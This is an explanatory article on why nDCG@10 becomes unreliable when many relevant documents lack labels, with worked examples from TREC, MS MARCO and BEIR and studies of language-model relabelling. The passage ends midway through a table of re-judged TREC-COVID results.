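# Why nDCG@10 becomes unreliable when many relevant documents are unlabelled, and how well language models can grade retrieval instead

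## What does nDCG@10 measure, and where do its relevance labels come from?

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science concerned with finding documents in a large body of text that answer a query. Web search engines do this, and so do the components that fetch passages for a chatbot to read before it replies. Researchers compare such systems by numerical scores, and one of the most widely used is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It runs from 0 to 1, and a system scores well by putting documents that people have already labelled as relevant near the top of its list.

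Those labels belong to a test collection, which has three parts, as Sanderson (2010) explains in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*: a corpus of documents, a set of queries (often called topics), and the relevance labels (called qrels), which record how relevant particular documents are to particular queries. A researcher loads the corpus into a search system, submits each query and saves the ranked list it returns. Together, the saved lists are called a run. An evaluation program looks up the run's documents among the labels and computes the score. Because the corpus, queries and labels stay fixed, two laboratories can compare their systems without exchanging code.

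In most evaluations, the system receives only the short title of a search topic, while the person who labels the documents also sees a fuller statement of the information sought. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) reproduces a topic titled "Black Bear Attacks". Its description asks how frequent such attacks are worldwide and what causes them, and a longer narrative adds that reports of wildlife officials' countermeasures are also relevant. The labeller either marks each document as relevant or not, or gives it a grade, for instance from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant).

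### From grades to a score

The measure comes from Järvelin and Kekäläinen's *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002). They objected that yes-or-no labels give a system as much credit for a marginally relevant document as for an excellent one. They instead treated the grade as a gain, the value a reader gets from the document, and reduced that gain the lower the document ranks, because fewer readers get that far.

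In the form now common, the program divides the gain at rank i by log₂(i + 1) and adds up the first ten results:

DCG@10 = Σ gain(i) / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 10

A document keeps its full gain at rank 1, 63% at rank 2, half at rank 3, and about 29% at rank 10. (The 2002 article divides by log₂(i) instead and leaves the first two ranks undiscounted.) Documents below rank 10 don't count, on the theory that many people never open the second page of results.

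The sum alone is hard to read, since a query with many good documents allows a higher total than a query with one. So the program also builds an ideal list. It takes all the documents labelled for the query, sorts them from the highest grade to the lowest, and computes the same sum over the first ten:

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / ideal DCG@10

The ideal list depends only on the labels, so the denominator for each query is the same for every system. A run's score is the unweighted average of its nDCG@10 over all queries.

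The gain is commonly defined in one of two ways. The first uses the grade itself. The second, used in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005), is 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which turns grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 into gains of 0, 1, 3 and 7. A grade-3 document then counts as much as seven grade-1 documents, rather than three. The two definitions give the same gains for yes-or-no labels but different gains for graded ones, and software differs in which it offers. PyTorch's *ignite.metrics.rec_sys.NDCG*, according to its documentation, supports more than one gain and uses the exponential one by default.

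Suppose an assessor has labelled all twelve articles in a corpus for the query about bear attacks. Article A has grade 2, B has grade 3, C has grade 1, and the other nine have grade 0. A system returns A first, B third and C sixth.

| Article | Grade | Rank | Discount | Contribution, gain = grade | Contribution, gain = 2^grade − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 3.500 |
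| C | 1 | 6 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| DCG@10 | | | | 3.856 | 6.856 |
| Ideal DCG@10 (order B, A, C) | | | | 4.762 | 9.393 |
| nDCG@10 | | | | 0.81 | 0.73 |

If the system swapped A and B, so that the best article came first, the score would rise to 0.91 under the first formula and 0.94 under the second. The exponential gain lowers the score more when the best article is misplaced, so correcting the order raises it more. Scores from the two formulas are therefore not comparable, even on the same run and the same labels.

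### Why most documents have no label

The assessor in the example read every document, and the earliest test collections were labelled the same way. For the Cranfield II collection of the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon gathered 1,400 documents (titles, author names and abstracts, mostly from aeronautics) from the reference lists of about 200 recent papers. He asked each paper's author to write down the question the paper addressed and to rate its references against that question on a five-point scale. According to Sanderson, Cleverdon's students then checked every document against all 221 questions, about 309,000 pairs, and sent any further candidates to the authors to judge.

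The method's assumptions are now called the Cranfield paradigm. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) lists them. Three of them are that the documents and information needs do not change, that one document's relevance does not depend on any other document, and that every document has a label for every query. If the third assumption holds, all the relevant documents are known, so the ideal list used in nDCG is the best possible ranking.

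Labelling every document became impractical as collections grew. In 1999 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation exercise sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built a collection called TREC-8 with roughly 525,000 full-text documents and 50 topics. Labelling every document for every topic would have required 26 million decisions. Soboroff estimates that assessing a typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks.

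Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen suggested pooling in 1975, and TREC was the first to carry it out. The organisers choose a set of submitted runs, take the top documents from each down to a fixed depth, and merge them into one pool per topic without duplicates. An assessor, if possible the person who wrote the topic, labels each document in the pool without knowing which system found it. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) reports that 41 groups submitted 129 runs to TREC-8, and the organisers pooled 71 of them to a depth of 100. Without overlap, each pool would have held 7,100 documents, but the runs had so many documents in common that the average pool held about 1,740. The assessors labelled 86,830 topic-document pairs in all, a third of one percent of those possible.

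The remaining documents are unjudged. When one appears in a run, the scoring program usually treats it as if an assessor had judged it irrelevant, a rule that *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) states in its account of a TREC collection on COVID-19. The document's gain in nDCG@10 is therefore 0.

Voorhees and colleagues argue that enough top-ranked documents from a varied set of good systems should include most of the relevant ones, so ignoring the rest does little harm when comparing systems. This depends on the pool's variety and depth. In TREC-8, 13 manual runs added variety. People intervened in these searches, sometimes at length, and the runs supplied most of the relevant documents that only one group had found. Sufficient depth is harder to maintain as corpora grow. Voorhees (2020), in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, explains that a pool of depth 100 once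 reached past the many relevant documents that repeat the topic's own words. A much larger corpus contains enough of those to fill the pool, so assessors may never see a relevant document that uses other words.

Burges and colleagues ran into the problem in 2005. Their test set came from a commercial search engine, and only about 1% of its documents had labels. They thought their nDCG scores were low probably in part because some relevant documents near the top of the lists had no labels.

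### One label per query

With pooling, assessors label many documents for each of a few dozen queries. MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection used to train many retrieval models, instead has thousands of queries with very few labelled documents for each. Its passage corpus holds 8.8 million extracts from web pages, and its queries are questions that people typed into Bing.

Microsoft's labels are sparse because of how it collected them. Bing retrieved documents for each question, and software extracted ten candidate passages from them. An assessor saw all ten together and marked one that contained an answer, or occasionally more than one. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, point out that assessors did not have to mark every passage with an answer and were not encouraged to pick the best one. Of the 6,980 queries in the development set, which researchers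 use for public testing, 6,590 (94%) have exactly one known relevant passage, and none has more than four. The collection has no negative labels, so an unmarked passage may be one that an assessor passed over or one that no assessor saw.

TREC later pooled runs over the same 8.8 million passages for its 2019 Deep Learning Track, so the two approaches can be compared. Lin and colleagues count 1.07 relevant passages per query in the MS MARCO development set and 58.2 in the TREC set, treating any grade above 0 as relevant. The queries differ, but a gap this large is due more to how thoroughly assessors looked for relevant passages than to the queries.

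| Collection | Documents | Queries | Labels per query | Share of corpus labelled, per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield II | 1,400 | 221 | 1,400 | 100% |
| TREC-8 | about 525,000 | 50 | about 1,740 | 0.33% |
| TREC 2019 Deep Learning, passages | 8.8 million | 43 | 215 | 0.0024% |
| MS MARCO development set, passages | 8.8 million | 6,980 | 1.07 | 0.00001% |

MS MARCO's own leaderboard uses mean reciprocal rank rather than nDCG. That metric depends only on how high the first labelled passage is ranked. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that scores densely and sparsely labelled collections with the same metric, nDCG@10. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets from nine kinds of search task to test how well retrieval models handle material unlike their training data. Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 because precision and recall ignore the order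 of the results, and reciprocal rank and average precision cannot use graded labels.

nDCG@10 has since become the main score usually reported for embedding models and rerankers. Embedding models turn queries and documents into vectors and match the ones that lie close together. Rerankers reorder the candidates found by a first search that uses less compute. ZeroEntropy, which makes rerankers, calls nDCG@10 "the field default".

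The BEIR datasets behind that number vary widely in how many relevant documents are labelled per query, from an average of 1.0 in ArguAna, a set for retrieving arguments, to 493.5 in the COVID-19 collection. When a query has only one labelled relevant document and the label is yes-or-no, the ideal sum is 1, so nDCG@10 depends only on where that document is ranked. The score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth, and 0 for anywhere lower. When a query has several hundred, a system needs a relevant document in each of the top ten places to get a perfect score.

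### Measuring agreement

Relevance labels would be open to dispute even if there were enough of them because, as Lin and colleagues stress, each label is an opinion. One assessor may judge an article about grizzlies relevant to "Black Bear Attacks" because they think the searcher cares about bears in general, while another may reject it because it covers the wrong species. A commonly cited figure for the overlap between two assessors is 60%, but published values range from around 30% to above 70%, depending on the study and how agreement was measured.

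Raw agreement flatters labellers when most documents are irrelevant, because two people who say "irrelevant" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of documents on which the two agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose two assessors label the same 100 documents and each marks 20 as relevant, but only 10 documents are on both lists. They agree on those 10 and on 70 irrelevant ones, so their observed agreement, p, is 0.80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

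Someone choosing between search systems may care less about individual labels than about which system scores higher. Kendall's tau is the standard way to compare two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

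Suppose one set of labels ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. The order is the same for five of the six pairs of systems and reversed for one (B and C), so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

With so few systems, swapping one pair lowers tau a lot. Across a hundred systems, a tau of 0.9 still means that one pair in twenty is ordered differently. Voorhees and colleagues add that tau treats all swaps alike, so swapping two systems whose scores don't differ meaningfully can lower it as much as swapping two whose scores do.

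Replacing one assessor's labels with another's often changes the systems' scores quite a bit, but Lin and colleagues report that the order of the systems usually holds, with tau consistently above 0.9. Disagreements that affect all the systems about equally leave the ranking unchanged because the scores shift together, but the ranking can change if the disagreements mainly affect one system.

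## How do missing labels distort an nDCG@10 score?

A relevant document without a label can distort nDCG@10 in two ways. If a system returns it in the top ten, the scoring program gives it no credit, which makes the DCG too small and lowers the score. The program also leaves it out of the ideal list, which may make the ideal DCG too small and raise the score. The final score can therefore be too low or too high, though it is usually too low for systems that find many unlabelled relevant documents.

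### When a new label raises or lowers a score

Take yes-or-no labels, and write d(i) for the discount at rank i. Suppose a query has L labelled relevant documents, fewer than ten, and an assessor now labels one more, which the system had placed at rank r. The DCG grows by d(r). The ideal list gains an entry at rank L + 1, so the ideal DCG grows by d(L + 1):

new score = (DCG + d(r)) / (ideal DCG + d(L + 1))

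The score rises exactly when d(r) / d(L + 1) is greater than the old score. If the document was outside the system's top ten, d(r) counts as zero and the score falls, unless it was already zero. If the system ranked the document at L + 1 or higher, the score rises. At lower ranks in the top ten, the change depends on the old score. With four labels, a newly labelled document at rank 10 gives a ratio of 0.289 / 0.387, or 0.75, so it would raise a score of 0.5 and lower a score of 0.9.

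Once ten relevant documents have labels, the ideal DCG is 4.544, the sum of all ten discounts, and further yes-or-no labels can't increase it. From then on, a missing label can only make a score too low.

Tan and Clarke (2014) note in *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference* that finding the true ideal DCG may require labelling the whole collection. In practice, researchers estimate it from the known relevant documents, and the estimate may grow when a changed ranking algorithm retrieves new ones. An nDCG score is therefore an estimate even for a run whose top ten results all have labels. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper add in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* that further assessment can lower such a run's score by finding relevant documents outside its top ten.

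With graded labels, one missing label can reverse the order of two systems that return the same documents. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues give examples in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, using two results and exponential gain. A query has a labelled document of grade 1 and an unlabelled document of grade 2. A system that returns the grade-1 document first scores 1.00, because the ideal ranking is computed without the unlabelled document, but its true score is 0.80. A system that returns them in the correct order scores 0.63, but its true score is 1.00. Since the first system's score is higher than its true score, setting unjudged documents to zero doesn't give a lower bound, though people often regard it as one.

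### Two systems in the wrong order

The errors are larger when many labels are missing. Suppose a corpus contains 40 documents relevant to a query, and assessors using yes-or-no labels have labelled 4 of them. System A returns ten relevant documents, but only the one at rank 3 has a label. System B returns labelled relevant documents at ranks 1 and 2, followed by eight that assessors judged irrelevant.

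| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| DCG@10 with 4 labels | 0.500 | 1.631 |
| Ideal DCG with 4 labels | 2.562 | 2.562 |
| **Observed nDCG@10** | **0.195** | **0.637** |
| DCG@10 with all 40 labels | 4.544 | 1.631 |
| Ideal DCG with all 40 labels | 4.544 | 4.544 |
| **True nDCG@10** | **1.000** | **0.359** |

A researcher with only the four labels would choose B, although eight of its ten results are irrelevant and all of A's are relevant. The program calculates B's DCG correctly, because B returned no unlabelled relevant documents. B's nDCG@10 is 77% too high only because the ideal list has four entries instead of ten.

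A's score is too low because its nine good unlabelled results add nothing to it. *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a lower performance ceiling, meaning that the fewer judged documents a ranking contains, the lower the best score it can get. With these labels, A would still score 0.195 if we replaced its nine unlabelled documents with the nine best unlabelled documents in the corpus.

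Just two more labels would correct the order. If an assessor labelled only the document that A ranked first, A would rise to 0.509 and B would fall to 0.553. Labelling A's second result too would put A ahead, by 0.645 to 0.494.

### The expected score of a perfect list

A's score of 0.195 isn't unusually low for a perfect list with so few labels. Suppose that L of the R relevant documents have labels, chosen at random, and that a system returns ten relevant documents. Each of the ten has a probability of L/R of having a label, so on average the program credits the system with L/R of the full 4.544. The ideal DCG depends on how many labels there are and not on which documents have them. Therefore

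expected nDCG@10 = (L / R) × 4.544 / ideal DCG of L labels

The expected score is the same if the labels are fixed and the system's ten results are a random draw from the relevant documents. It is 0.1 × 4.544 / 2.562 = 0.177 when 4 of 40 relevant documents are labelled, and 0.05 × 4.544 / 1 = 0.227 when 1 of 20 is. When the number of labels, L, is at least 10, the ideal DCG is also 4.544, so the expected score is L/R, where R is the number of relevant documents.

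| Relevant documents (R) | 1 label | 4 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 0.114 | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 400 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

Each column tends to zero as R, the number of relevant documents, grows. With L fixed, doubling R halves the expected score. A growing corpus usually contains more relevant documents, while the assessors' budget may stay the same. In that case, a system's score would decline towards zero even if it kept returning ten relevant documents for every query.

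Scores for single queries also vary widely around these averages. With 4 random labels among 40 relevant documents, a perfect system has a 30% chance of scoring 0 because none of its ten results has a label. With 1 label among 20, the chance is 50%. Two perfect systems can therefore get very different scores on the same query, and researchers need many queries to average out the noise.

When labels are missing at random, each system's expected score on a query is its true score multiplied by the same factor. This is because every relevant document in any system's list keeps its gain with probability L/R, and the ideal DCG is the same for all systems. The factor is never above 1, because adding entries to an ideal list lowers the average discount per entry. In the example above, the factor is 0.177, so with random labels A's expected score would be 0.177 and B's would be 0.064. B scored 0.637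 because both of its relevant documents had labels, which would happen by chance once in 130 times.

But the factor differs between queries, so a mean over queries gives more weight to those with the most complete labels. Dividing by the ideal DCG changes the weights too. A relevant document at rank 1 adds 1.0 to the score of a query with one document labelled relevant, but 0.22 to that of a query with ten or more. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023), which is about recommender systems, advises against the division partly because the ideal ranking requires full knowledge of what is relevant. It also proves by example that DCG and nDCG can rank two systems in opposite orders when averaged over queries, even though they agree on every query.

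### Why labels from older systems are worse than random ones

In a real collection the labels are seldom random, because assessors mostly see what earlier systems returned. The chance that a relevant document returned by a new system is labelled is above L/R if the system resembles the earlier ones, and below L/R if it works differently. Missing labels therefore no longer scale every system's score by the same factor.

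Suppose 10 of the 40 relevant documents repeat the query's words and the other 30 express the same thing in different words. The older systems matched words, so all 4 labels are in the first group. A word-matching system that returns those 10 documents has an expected score of 0.4 × 4.544 / 2.562, or 0.709. An embedding model that returns ten of the other 30 scores 0. Both lists contain only relevant documents, and both would have an expected score of 0.177 if the 4 labelled documents were chosen at random from the 40. Averaging over more queries doesn't remove the bias if every query has the same one.

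*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes a case of this in a TREC collection of about a million news articles. Most of the 50 pooled runs ranked documents containing the topic's title words highest. One run, from Sabir Research, instead built its queries from the 250 terms that occurred most often in relevant documents from an older collection. It scored slightly above the median, but it contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other run added to the pool. Without labels for those documents, its mean average precision, another score that rewards relevant documents near the top, would have fallen by 23%, from 0.266 to 0.202. One other run, which involved extensive human judgement, would have lost 12%, and the rest 8% or less. The Sabir run was scored fairly only because it was in the pool, and a similar system developed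 a year later would have been scored without those labels.

Lu and colleagues ran the same kind of test for nDCG, scoring each run as if it had never contributed to the pool. The runs lost an average of 1% of their score on TREC-8 and 19% on ClueWeb09, a much larger collection of web pages. Runs from the same group tend to find the same documents, so leaving out one run at a time understates the loss for a truly new system. When Lu and colleagues removed related runs together, the losses rose to 3% on TREC-8 and 42% on ClueWeb09.

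Experiments that delete labels at random therefore make a metric look more robust to missing labels than it is. Sakai (2009) observed in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments* that most earlier studies had deleted labels this way, and tested nine metrics with labels removed in a more realistic, biased way.

### More labels, lower scores

Biased labels can also make scores too high across a whole benchmark. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) added 29,824 relevant passages to the 6,976 already labelled for 3,657 queries from seven datasets. Two language models debated each label, and people decided when the models still disagreed. The average number of relevant passages per query rose from 1.9 to 10.1.

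After the new labels were added, mean nDCG@10 over 25 systems fell from 0.37 to 0.34. It rose by 0.08 on MS MARCO and fell by between 0.01 and 0.07 on the other six datasets. Yet the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten rose for every system, by an average of 17 percentage points. Ban and colleagues explain that nDCG@10 fell because the ideal DCG grew by more than the DCG.

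Randomly missing labels can't easily explain this, because restoring them raises scores on average. If the new labels are right, the original labels on those six datasets must have been concentrated on passages that the systems already ranked highly. Three systems that rewrite the query before searching gained 0.04 to 0.07, while most of the others scored lower. This fits the same explanation, since those three would have been returning relevant passages that weren't in the original labelled set.

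The fall in nDCG@10 scores after many labels are added is better understood as a correction. Most of the old scores compared results with an ideal list of one or two passages, which is much easier to match than a list of ten. Ban and colleagues instead suggest that nDCG@10 may be a poor fit for benchmarks with many added labels.

### When far more than ten documents are relevant

Complete labels would remove all these errors, but nDCG@10 would still miss some differences between systems. If a query has 40 relevant documents and the labels are yes-or-no, any ten of them in the top ten score 1.0, in any order. Four systems could each return ten relevant documents, with no overlap, and tie. A system that ranks the remaining 30 directly below its top ten would also score the same as one that misses them all.

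Ties become common well before systems are perfect. Suppose each result from system C has a 95% chance of being relevant and each result from system D a 98% chance, independently of the others. Their expected scores are 0.95 and 0.98, but C gets a perfect score on 60% of queries and D on 82%. If their errors are unrelated, they tie at 1.0 on about half the queries, and only the other half help show which is better. Graded labels delay the problem because a perfect score then requires ten documents of the highest grade, if that many exist. Ties become common again once a corpus has many more than ten documents of that grade.

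This happened in TREC's 2021 Deep Learning Track, which used a much bigger corpus than earlier editions. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) report in *Too many Relevants* that measures of the first few results couldn't distinguish the systems, because many topics had enough relevant documents to make the maximum score easy to reach. The assessors had also used up their budget before finding an adequate sample of the relevant documents, so the labels couldn't reliably measure how many of them each system had found. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025), the pools for longer queries contained an average of 147.1 relevant documents.

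Smaller collections can have queries like this too. For the 281 Twitter-Conflict queries in *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), pooling raised the median number of known relevant documents from 6 to 12, and one query had 143. Before pooling, the typical query had too few to fill an ideal list of ten.

Missing labels can hide this saturation. If only 4 of 40 relevant documents have labels, systems whose top ten results are all relevant no longer tie, but the differences between their scores depend on which documents the assessors happened to see.

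### Precision, recall and reciprocal rank

Researchers often report simpler metrics alongside nDCG, and *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) defines several. Precision@10 is the share of the top ten that is relevant. Recall@10 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top ten. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. The table shows these three metrics for systems A and B, counting reciprocal rank as 0 if the top ten has no labelled relevant document. The last column gives A's expected score if the four labels were random.

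| Metric | A, observed | A, true | B, observed | B, true | A, with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.195 | 1.000 | 0.637 | 0.359 | 0.177 |
| Precision@10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Recall@10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

With four labels, all four metrics put B ahead. With complete labels A wins on three, and the two systems tie on reciprocal rank.

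Precision@10 always divides by ten, so a missing label can make it too low but never too high. It is exact once every document in a system's top ten has a label, even if many relevant documents elsewhere remain undiscovered. Reciprocal rank can't be too high either, because a missing label can only move the first known relevant document further down. But a single label can change reciprocal rank dramatically. System A's score would rise from 0.33 to 1.00 if an assessor labelled its first result relevant.

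Recall divides by the number of known relevant documents, even when there are more than ten. If labels are missing at random, the numerator and denominator shrink in proportion, so recall stays correct on average. Pooling doesn't lose labels at random, and Buckley and colleagues warn that pooled collections may generally overestimate recall, because relevant documents that no system found are missing from the denominator. B's recall in the table is ten times too high for this reason.

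Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) add in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* that recall can't be computed in a large and changing collection, because nobody knows how many documents are relevant. They count nDCG among the measures that don't need this number. With yes-or-no labels, nDCG@10 can do without it only if at least ten relevant documents are known, because with fewer, the ideal DCG depends on how many there are.

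nDCG and recall can move in opposite directions when the labels change because nDCG's denominator has a limit and recall's does not. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) replaced the existing labels in four datasets with labels from a language model, which labelled more documents as relevant. Mean nDCG rose by 0.1% to 51%, depending on the dataset, while recall fell by 17% to 39%. The shifts were similar for all the systems tested, so most changes in their order were between systems with nearly equal scores.

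## How common are unlabelled relevant documents, and do they change which system wins?

Researchers estimate how many relevant documents a collection has missed by having someone judge the unjudged results near the top of systems' lists. The share that proved relevant was 4% in a retest of TREC-8, where the order of the systems hardly changed, and 78% in a collection of arguments from debating websites, where the systems below the winner changed places. Collections with one label per query are the most exposed to missing labels, and MS MARCO is the best studied of them.

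### MS MARCO's single answers

Arabzadeh and colleagues tested in 2021 whether people prefer MS MARCO's labelled passage to the one a modern system ranks first. Their system was a word-matching search followed by two rerankers, and it ranked 30th on the public leaderboard. It put the labelled passage first on 1,868 of the 6,980 development queries. For the other 5,112, crowd workers compared the system's top passage with the labelled one side by side, and chose the system's passage as the better answer 58.6% of the time.

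As a check, the workers also compared the labelled passage with the system's second choice for the 1,868 queries where the system and the label agreed. They preferred the labelled passage 65.7% of the time, so they weren't simply drawn to unlabelled text. If the labelled passage was always better, the workers erred about a third of the time. The same error rate in the main comparison would mean that the system's passage was really better for about 77% of the queries. That figure is probably too high, because some of the second choices may have been better than the labelled passage, in which case the workers erred less often.

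A preference doesn't prove that the preferred passage is relevant or that the other isn't, and often both are. The developers of RocketQA, a retrieval model that led the leaderboard at the time, checked relevance more directly. They read top-ranked passages that had no label and found 70% of them relevant, according to Arabzadeh and colleagues.

To examine the leaderboard itself, Arabzadeh and colleagues next took 500 queries and pooled each one's labelled passage with the top passages from 12 runs. Workers compared every pair in each pool, and the passage that won the most comparisons became the new label. For 46 queries, three passages beat one another in a circle, so all three became labels. The original labels won only 46.6% of their comparisons.

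Scoring 16 runs with the new labels gave a Kendall's tau of 0.65 against the leaderboard order, which means 21 of the 120 pairs of runs swapped order. Most of the swaps were near the top. The run that had been first fell to seventh, and the third became first. A run that always put the originally labelled document first, and so had a perfect score under the old labels, would now score 0.33 and lose to 12 of the 16 real runs.

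These scores are mean reciprocal ranks, but with one label per query, nDCG@10 also depends on the rank of the labelled passage, so changing the label would affect it too. The experiment slightly exaggerates the effect because it left out queries on which the 12 runs and the label all agreed. Such queries are probably rare, since all 16 runs put the labelled passage first on only 117 of the 6,980 queries.

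The TREC Deep Learning Track provides a second test because it has both MS MARCO's sparse labels and fuller ones from TREC assessors. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* orders the submitted runs by reciprocal rank on the sparse labels and by nDCG@10 on the fuller ones, and compares the two orders.

| Kendall's tau, sparse against fuller labels | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
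| Document ranking | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Passage ranking | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The two metrics would disagree somewhat even with the same labels, but that doesn't explain why agreement fell. Wrong labels don't seem to be the cause either. In 2021, the TREC assessors rejected only 7% of the documents and 15% of the passages that MS MARCO had labelled relevant, although they judged fewer than 70 of each.

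One reason is that Microsoft added millions of web pages to the corpus in 2021, none of which could have a positive MS MARCO label. About 22% of the pages came from the old corpus, but in some runs those old pages filled 72% of the top ten. Those runs did very well on the sparse labels and less well on nDCG@10. When the organisers removed the new pages from both the runs and the labels, tau for document ranking rose from 0.43 to 0.56.

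### When models train on the gaps

The track's organisers suspect that those runs had learned to prefer old pages because every positive example in their training data was an old page. Ordinary missing labels can mislead a model in a similar way. A retrieval model learns from queries paired with relevant and irrelevant passages. If a passage marked "irrelevant" is actually an unlabelled relevant one, it trains the model to rank a good result lower. For this reason, RocketQA's developers changed how they sampled irrelevant passages.

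In 2025, researchers studied how missing labels in training data affect retrieval models, using the BGE training collection of 1.6 million query-passage pairs from 15 datasets. Removing eight of the datasets cut the collection by more than half but raised a model's nDCG@10 on BEIR by 0.01. This doesn't isolate the effect of missing labels, since a dataset can be harmful for other reasons. They then used language models to find relevant passages marked as irrelevant, and relabelled them. Two retrieval models trained on the corrected data gained 0.007 to 0.014 on BEIR, and 0.017 to 0.018 on a newer benchmark, AIR-Bench. Rerankers improved by similar amounts.

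The BEIR gains are small, but they come from correcting labels alone. They may also be underestimates, because BEIR is missing labels too, and a model gets no credit for retrieving a relevant passage that is unlabelled.

### Which passage gets the label

If people had picked MS MARCO's labels at random from all the relevant passages, comparisons between systems would be much more reliable. Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, tested this by building a collection in which they knew nearly all the relevant passages. They took their queries from Wikipedia's "list of" articles. Each query names a group, such as journals about linguistics, and a passage is relevant if it shows that something belongs to the group. They used links between articles to find about 250,000 candidate passages, which GPT-4 labelled. Human raters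 checked 1,300 of the labels and agreed with 84.7% of them.

The finished collection has 1,196 queries with an average of 50 relevant passages each. Rassin and colleagues ranked 12 systems by recall over the top 20 results, first with all the labels and then with only one label per query.

| The one label kept for each query | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| A random relevant passage (mean of 1,000 trials) | 0.936 | 3.2% |
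| The one from the most-linked article | 0.696 | 15.1% |
| The shortest | 0.696 | 15.1% |
| The longest | 0.545 | 22.75% |
| The first that a given system finds (mean of 12 systems) | 0.616 | 19.2% |

Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so labelling a random relevant passage reversed the order of about two pairs, while labelling the longest one reversed 15. The random result fits the arithmetic in the previous section, where randomly missing labels lowered every system's expected score on a query by the same factor. But drawing a random relevant passage requires first finding most of the relevant ones.

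In the last row, which is closer to common practice, an assessor reads down one system's results and stops at the first relevant passage. This favours systems that search in a similar way to that one. When the labels came from BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain, another word-matching system called QLD beat all the others except BM25. QLD finished last when the labels came from any of four systems that use embeddings.

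Missing labels are less likely to reverse the order of two systems when the difference between them is large, but they still can. With labels chosen by one system, 17.1% of pairs were in the wrong order even when the difference under full labels was highly significant (p below 0.01). The error was 33.3% for p between 0.01 and 0.05, and 50%, the same as chance, for differences that weren't significant. To reduce the error to about 10%, Rassin and colleagues needed labels for about a fifth of the relevant passages when the difference was highly significant, and for almost all of them when it wasn't significant.

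Queries that ask for every member of a group have more relevant passages than most questions people type into a search engine. The choice of label would probably matter less for a question with only two or three relevant passages.

### Two BEIR datasets, judged again

Pooled collections have more labels per query, but those labels may also favour the kind of system that supplied the pool. Thakur and colleagues checked this in *BEIR* (2021) on TREC-COVID, a collection of 171,332 scientific articles and 50 queries for which TREC had pooled results from many teams. They followed the original guidelines to judge 980 query-document pairs that their systems had returned and TREC's assessors hadn't seen. They didn't know which system had found each document.

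The table gives Hole@10, the share of top-ten results that were unjudged, and nDCG@10 before and after the extra judging.

| System | Method | Hole@10 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25+CE | BM25, then a reranker | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 | +0.003 |
| docT5query | BM25, with generated queries added to documents | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 | +0.001 |
| BM25 | Word matching | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 | +0.012 |
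| ColBERT | One vector for each word | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 | +0.058 |
| SPARTA | Word matching with learned weights | 12.4% | 0.538 | 0.624 | +0.086 |
| ANCE | Embeddings | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 | +0.081 |
| DeepCT | Word matching with learned weights | 19.4% | 0.406 | 0.472 | +0.066 |
| DPR | Embeddings | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 | +0.113 |
| TAS-B | Embeddings | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 | +0.074 |

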